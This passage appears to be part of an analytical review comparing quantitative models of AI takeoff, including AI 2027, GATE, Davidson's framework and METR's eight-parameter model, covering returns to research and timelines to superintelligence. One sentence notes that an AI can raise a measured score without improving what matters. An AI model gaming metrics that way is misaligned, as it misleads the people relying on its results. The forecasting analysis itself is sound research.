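The model may also have underestimated taste, given how well Claude Opus 5.5 did in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests. Or the model may have been closer to the truth than METR's estimate.

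These explanations have different consequences for the takeoff. If the model missed only the benefit of nearly complete coding automation, M and β are unaffected. Research would speed up sooner, but an explosion on fixed chips would be no more likely. If AIs' taste started from a higher level than expected, an SAR would arrive sooner. M rises only if taste is also improving faster with each gain in effective compute. A higher M makes it more likely that progress will keep accelerating after AI takes over research.

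A single speedup of 1.7 can't distinguish between these cases. Researchers could distinguish between them by measuring coding speed and taste separately and repeating the measurements as models improve, provided they also tracked how much compute each company was using for experiments.

### From an SAR to general ability

In their November forecasts for general ability, Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance of a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028. These forecasts also depend on their assumption that skill at AI research carries over to other work. Tadepalli objects that METR's report didn't test this.

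The replacement model also assumes that research taste is one skill that improves at one rate. *AI Takeoff* (2026), an outside model by ronbodkin derived from the November update, divides it into two. "Transfer" is how much of a gain in a small experiment survives at full scale, and "validity" is how well the measured result reflects what the researchers want, such as a more useful model. An AI can practise judging transfer because a larger experiment soon shows whether it was right. Judging validity is harder to learn, since the real value may show up only in use and an AI can raise a score without improving anything that matters.

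In ronbodkin's main case, judgement about transfer improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, which is the same rate the AI Futures Model uses for taste as a whole. Judgement about validity improves by only 0.5. With these rates, a TED-AI arrives in February 2029. Raising the rate for validity to 3 moves the date to June 2027, close to the July 2027 median that ronbodkin gives for the AI Futures Project.

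The 0.5 is a guess, so the 2029 date is no better established than the 2027 one. But changing that rate alone moves the arrival of a TED-AI by 20 months, and existing tests of AI taste mostly use problems with a reliable score, where validity hardly matters.

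## Other quantitative models of the same transition

Most other models of this transition treat AI ability as a quantity that grows with computing power and better algorithms, instead of using a list of milestones. They calculate how fast it grows as AI takes over the research. Several build on Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). *GATE* (2025), an economic model discussed below, borrows Davidson's central idea.

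### From growing chips to fixed chips

In Davidson's model, the more effective compute goes into training an AI, the larger the share of human tasks it can do. This relationship is set by two numbers, the effective compute needed to automate every task and the smaller amount at which AI begins to affect the economy noticeably. Davidson calls the ratio between them the FLOP gap, after the unit for counting a computer's arithmetic operations. If the gap is 10,000-fold and effective compute grows tenfold a year, AI crosses it in four years. In the model, AI also takes over part of the research into chips and algorithms during this period, which shortens it.

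Davidson's median time from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them was about three years. This is compatible with AI 2027's one year because the two estimates cover different periods. Davidson's period starts much earlier, since an AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks falls far short of a superhuman coder (SC), and it also ends earlier, at human-level performance.

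The 2023 model includes hardware research, which the takeoff forecast leaves out. Davidson estimated from data on graphics chips between 2006 and 2022 that each doubling of research input gave about 5.2 doublings of computing power per dollar, several times the usual estimates for software. However, manufacturing delays each hardware improvement.

Davidson and Houlden modeled only the feedback loop in AI software in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). Their model starts when AI has fully automated AI research, and it adds no chips. Its three main inputs are how much faster software progress becomes at that moment, the returns to research effort (r), and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. For r, they use a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen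 in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

A year of progress here means the combined gains from better hardware and software in a recent year. The forecast instead counts human-only years, which deliver less and less progress as ideas get harder to find. Even allowing for this difference in units, the two results describe different outcomes. Ten years of progress at the recent pace would be an enormous change, but Davidson and Houlden's model does not imply that it would end in artificial superintelligence (ASI).

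The paper's estimate of the limits came from interviews about how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain. In the online discussion of the paper, one of its authors agreed with a critic that the uncertainty about this input was much wider than the simulation allowed. A wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

### The dispute over r

Chan and colleagues use the standard equation from the economics of innovation:

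growth in *A* per unit of time = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research labour speeds up progress, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AIs do all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*. Progress then accelerates if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are greater than 1.

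Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. These estimates are uncertain. Their 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and the first two include values at which progress would slow down. The estimates also rely on a proxy for labour input, the number of people who have published papers in the area.

Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for training efficiency, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. This calculation assumes no initial speedup from the AIs. If they made research five times faster from their first day, the same doublings would take three and a half months.

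AI 2027's r of about 4 would make progress accelerate much more. That value comes from a guess about how many years the work would take humans alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend it by arguing that measured efficiency gains, even after Davidson's adjustment, understate the value of new abilities.

Chan and colleagues' version of the equation shows how large the disagreement is. They assume that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, though they call this assumption questionable. For r to be 4 instead of 1.4, doubling efficiency would have to be worth about seven times as many researchers. This is conceivable because, as they point out, no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace one genius. However, no experiment has measured how many researchers a doubling of efficiency is worth.

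The next table shows how heavily the forecast's formula for the typical takeoff depends on r. It varies r and keeps the forecast's multipliers and its four human years for the first step.

| r | Time from SC to ASI on fixed chips |
|---|---|
| 4.0 (AI 2027) | 10 months |
| 1.9 (highest of the three areas) | 4.5 years |
| 1.4 (average of the three areas) | 21 years |
| 1.2 (Davidson) | 60 years |

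These figures show that AI 2027's one-year result doesn't hold with the data-based values unless something else also changes. They aren't estimates of what Davidson would expect, because the forecast's formula treats r as a measure of ability, while his data measure efficiency.

Even an agreed value of r wouldn't settle how sharply progress accelerates, because that depends on the difference between λ and β, and r is their ratio. GATE relies on a study of computer chess and other fields, which gives an r of 1.25, close to the average above, but with a λ of only 0.4 and a β of 0.32. With those exponents, each doubling of software efficiency takes 95% as long as the last, and from the same starting pace it takes more than six years for progress to become ten times as fast. By then software would be about three trillion times as efficient, which may be beyond any physical limit. The forecast's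 formula in effect sets λ to 1, and its critics and defenders argue mostly about r.

### GATE, where money does the research

GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) simulates the whole economy. Epoch AI describes its core as a feedback loop in which investment pays for the computation that trains and runs AI, AI automates more work, and the extra output pays for more investment. An imaginary planner divides the economy's resources to maximise the value of people's consumption over time.

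Software improves in GATE because the planner spends money on it:

growth rate of *S* = θ × *S*^(−0.32) × *I*^0.14 × (1 − log *S* / log *S*max)

*S* is software efficiency, starting at 1 in 2025. *I* is yearly spending on software research, θ is a constant set to match today's pace of improvement, and *S*max is the most that software can ever improve. The equation has no separate term for AI researchers, so better AI speeds up software only by making the economy richer and the research budget larger.

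This makes a rapid takeoff hard to produce. With these exponents, spending has to rise almost fivefold each time efficiency doubles to keep the pace of improvement from falling. GATE starts from $5 billion a year, so after four doublings annual spending would have to reach about $2.8 trillion. The exponent on spending is low partly because a company that doubles its research budget today can't hire twice as many good researchers. If AIs could do the research, companies could buy research labour much more easily. The default exponent is therefore least suitable for the period that AI 2027 describes, though users can raise it to as much as 1.

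The last part of the equation slows progress as software nears its ceiling. By default, the ceiling is 10,000 times today's efficiency, although the paper's explanation of the number gives 100,000. Davidson estimates around a trillion, based on the gap between the roughly 10^24 operations a human brain performs in its first 30 years and his median estimate of 10^36 operations to train a human-level AI.

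GATE gives three rough arguments for the lower number, and they are weak. One is Davidson's. Another, based on the least computation that could in principle learn to classify a standard set of images, leaves room for a ten-billion-fold improvement. The third is that algorithms have become about 10,000 times more efficient since 2014 and another 10,000-fold gain is more likely than not. That argument supports a lower limit on future progress better than an upper one. Epoch AI calls the number highly speculative and allows anything from 50 to 100 million.

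The choice matters long before software reaches the ceiling. Suppose progress follows Chan and colleagues' average exponents but slows by GATE's rule. With a ceiling of 10,000, the pace peaks at less than 4 times today's once software has improved about 770-fold, then falls. With a ceiling of 100,000 it peaks at about 7 times, and with a trillion at about 1,600 times. A reader who believes the lowest ceiling can therefore accept that r is above 1 and still expect far slower progress than AI 2027 forecasts.

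Compute grows in GATE, but the cost rises steeply when the planner tries to expand it quickly. A chip factory takes about two years to build, and about 30% of computing hardware wears out or becomes obsolete each year. The model leaves out limits on data, which could make its projected automation too fast. It also leaves out AI's contribution to research outside computing, which could make its projected economic growth too slow. Models of this kind often predict that growth levels off after full automation, and the paper leaves checking that prediction to future work. GATE is therefore a poor guide to what happens after an SC, and can't be used to estimate when superintelligence will arrive.

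### Whether research or the wider economy comes first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will transform the world mainly by doing ordinary work throughout the economy, and less by automating research. They think past growth came more from accumulating equipment and spreading known methods than from formal research. In GATE, a mathematical version of this idea, most growth comes from adding "digital workers" to one kind of task after another. If Erdil and Barnett are right, AI should be doing a large share of all work before anything like a software intelligence explosion happens, and the explosion may never happen.

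This argument combines a claim about where most of AI's economic value will come from with a claim about how a company could reach superintelligence. AI 2027 doesn't need to dispute the first claim, because a company could earn nearly all its income from customers who use AI for accounting and still reach superintelligence through its research department.

The other claim, about the order of events, does threaten the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that companies will automate AI research early because they have the incentive and the data. Evidence from 2026 favours them so far. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1% in March. The best models available around then could complete about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor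 Index. The two percentages measure different things, but companies clearly aren't waiting until the rest of the economy is automated to automate AI research.

Erdil and Barnett could still be right about the later steps. The remaining three quarters of the research may include the parts that need the broadest abilities, and going from superintelligent research to ASI requires competence in every field.

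### METR's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thought it was too sensitive to some of them, and found that changing one parameter could move the predicted arrival of an automated coder (AC) from 2028 to 2049. In February 2026, Kwa published an alternative model with eight parameters in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

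In this model AI can do a fraction *f* of research tasks, and people do the rest. The automated tasks take practically no time, so people can concentrate on what remains:

research output = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ

*L* is human labour, *C* is compute, and *f* is the share of tasks that AI does. When AI does half of the tasks, the researchers' labour counts double, and at 99% it counts a hundredfold. Research output raises software efficiency, with diminishing returns. As effective compute grows, *f* follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it.

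The median simulation passes 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, most simulations have software at least 1,000 times as efficient as at the start, and research output 300 to 3,000 times as high. The date depends most on how fast ideas get harder to find and how much effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. In Kwa's range for the second input, going from 50% to 99% automation takes anywhere from about 1,000 to 240 million times the effective compute.

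Most of this progress comes from chips. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. The exponent on labour, α, is between about 0.1 and 0.35, so a hundredfold increase in labour speeds up research only 1.6 to 5 times on the same chips. In the takeoff forecast's terms, a company with 99% of its research automated would have a progress multiplier of at most 5, the value that Kokotajlo and Lifland assume for a superhuman coder. With the exponent of 0.55 that Ryan Greenblatt uses, the same increase in labour would give a multiplier of 13.

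Measurements made since February fit the model badly. Lifland and colleagues' reading of METR's report on Anthropic implies a multiplier of about 2.4. Even with the highest α in Kwa's range, that multiplier would mean AI had already automated 92% of Anthropic's research, far more than the 26% the company reported for August. The two shares needn't match exactly, since people also use AI for work they supervise closely. Still, either labour matters more than the model assumes, or AI explains less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR thinks.

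METR's model stops before superintelligence because it has no separate term for research taste, which drives the later takeoff in the AI Futures Model. It includes early taste as part of planning a coding task but leaves out later taste, such as a superhuman researcher's better judgement. It also leaves out full automation, so progress can accelerate only if growth in chips or staff does. Kwa therefore presents the model as a forecast of when AI will automate research, and notes that takeoff could be faster than it predicts if superhuman taste makes research vastly more efficient.

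Kwa's model makes deliberately cautious assumptions in several places. Even so, Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. This supports AI 2027's claim that such AIs are coming, but is little evidence about what happens in the year after they arrive.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examined the mathematics that most of these models share. In their simplest form, the rate of improvement depends on the present level of ability:

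growth in *A* per unit of time = *k* × *A*^*r*

Here *r* is the exponent 1 + λ − β, not Davidson's ratio, though both are above 1 in exactly the same cases. When the exponent is above 1, ability reaches infinity in finite time. Modellers take this to mean that progress would become extremely fast before some limit stopped it, not that ability would literally become infinite.

Ord shows that this behaviour depends on treating improvement as continuous. Real AI development goes in rounds, because an AI has to design and build its successor before the successor can start work. If *A_n* is the ability after *n* rounds, then:

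*A_(n+1)* = *A_n* + *f*(*A_n*), where round *n* takes a time *T_n*

Ord calls *T_n* the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so ability stays finite however large the gains are. With a fixed generation time, a process that would reach infinity in the continuous model can still grow faster than any exponential.

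His main result is that ability becomes infinite by a certain date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. The generations must therefore shorten quickly enough. Generations that take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on are all finished within 4 years. If generation *n* takes 1/*n* years instead, the total time grows without limit, and ability does not become infinite by any fixed date, however large the gain in each generation.

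Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely, because training and testing a model will always take some time. In his scenario, progress accelerates while AI shortens the generation time, then settles into a much faster but steady exponential, and finally levels off.

The theorem matters less for AI 2027 than it might suggest, because the forecast needs only a large finite gain. Suppose every round doubles ability, the first takes four months, and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Ten rounds, a gain of about 1,000-fold, then take eight months. They take 14 months if no round can be shorter than one month, and 31 months if no round can be shorter than three. A minimum of weeks would therefore barely affect a one-year forecast, but a minimum of a few months would rule it out. Ord suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times, which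 would help show which case applies.

He also warns that measured returns can't establish whether growth will eventually explode, because that depends on the whole future course of the relationship. A value of r above 1 over a few years is evidence for an explosion, and a value below 1 is evidence against one, but neither is conclusive.

Ord's other criticism bears on the dispute over r. In many recent models, *A* stands for computational efficiency, so an "intelligence explosion" means a growing number of copies of a researcher whose intelligence stays the same. He regards such models as something of a lower bound, because AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent. This is close to Kokotajlo and Lifland's complaint about efficiency data, although it gives no estimate of how much to add.

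One of the models Ord has in mind is Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), in which software and hardware research speed each other up. Chan and colleagues report its finding that if automation advances fast enough in both, an intelligence explosion is possible in principle even though some tasks remain hard to automate. Davidson and colleagues define an explosion as growth to infinity in finite time, so Ord's point about generation times applies to their model, especially to hardware, where one generation can take years. No one has measured which tasks will resist automation or how much they would slow the rest.

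### Assumptions and results side by side

| Model | What drives progress | Diminishing returns | Compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | AI researchers | r of about 4, from guessed human-only years | Fixed | SC to ASI in about a year |
| Davidson (2023) | Chips, software and spending | Hardware returns of 5.2, from chip data | Grows | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in about 3 years |
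| Davidson and Houlden | AI researchers | r of 1.2, from efficiency data with adjustments | Fixed | 60% chance of over 3 years' progress in under 1 |
| Chan and colleagues | AI researchers | r of about 1.4, from efficiency data | Fixed | Progress 10 times as fast after 17 months |
| *GATE* | Investment | r of 1.25 for labour, but only 0.44 for money | Grows with investment | No date for ASI |
| AI Futures Model | Coding, taste and chips | Equivalent to an r of about 0.8 for taste alone | Grows | AC to ASI in about 5 years with Lifland's inputs |
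| METR | Chips, and people freed by automation | β between 0.3 and 1, an educated guess | Grows | 99% automation in 2032, no forecast beyond |

The models that estimate diminishing returns from past gains in software efficiency give fairly similar values of r, from 1.2 to 1.9. Their data overlap, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. AI 2027's value is 4, and nearly all of the difference comes from judgement about how much new abilities help research. The models' default limits on how far software can improve also rest on judgement, and they differ by a factor of 100 million.

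The importance of labour relative to compute falls in between. There are data, but Whitfill and Wu's estimates point in opposite directions depending on how they count experiments, so each modeller has had to choose. METR's choice means that extra labour helps little without more chips, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's means that it helps a lot. Modellers also choose whether to include any growth in compute. That choice explains part of the difference in timing, but none of these models gets from an SC to superintelligence in about a year on measured inputs alone.
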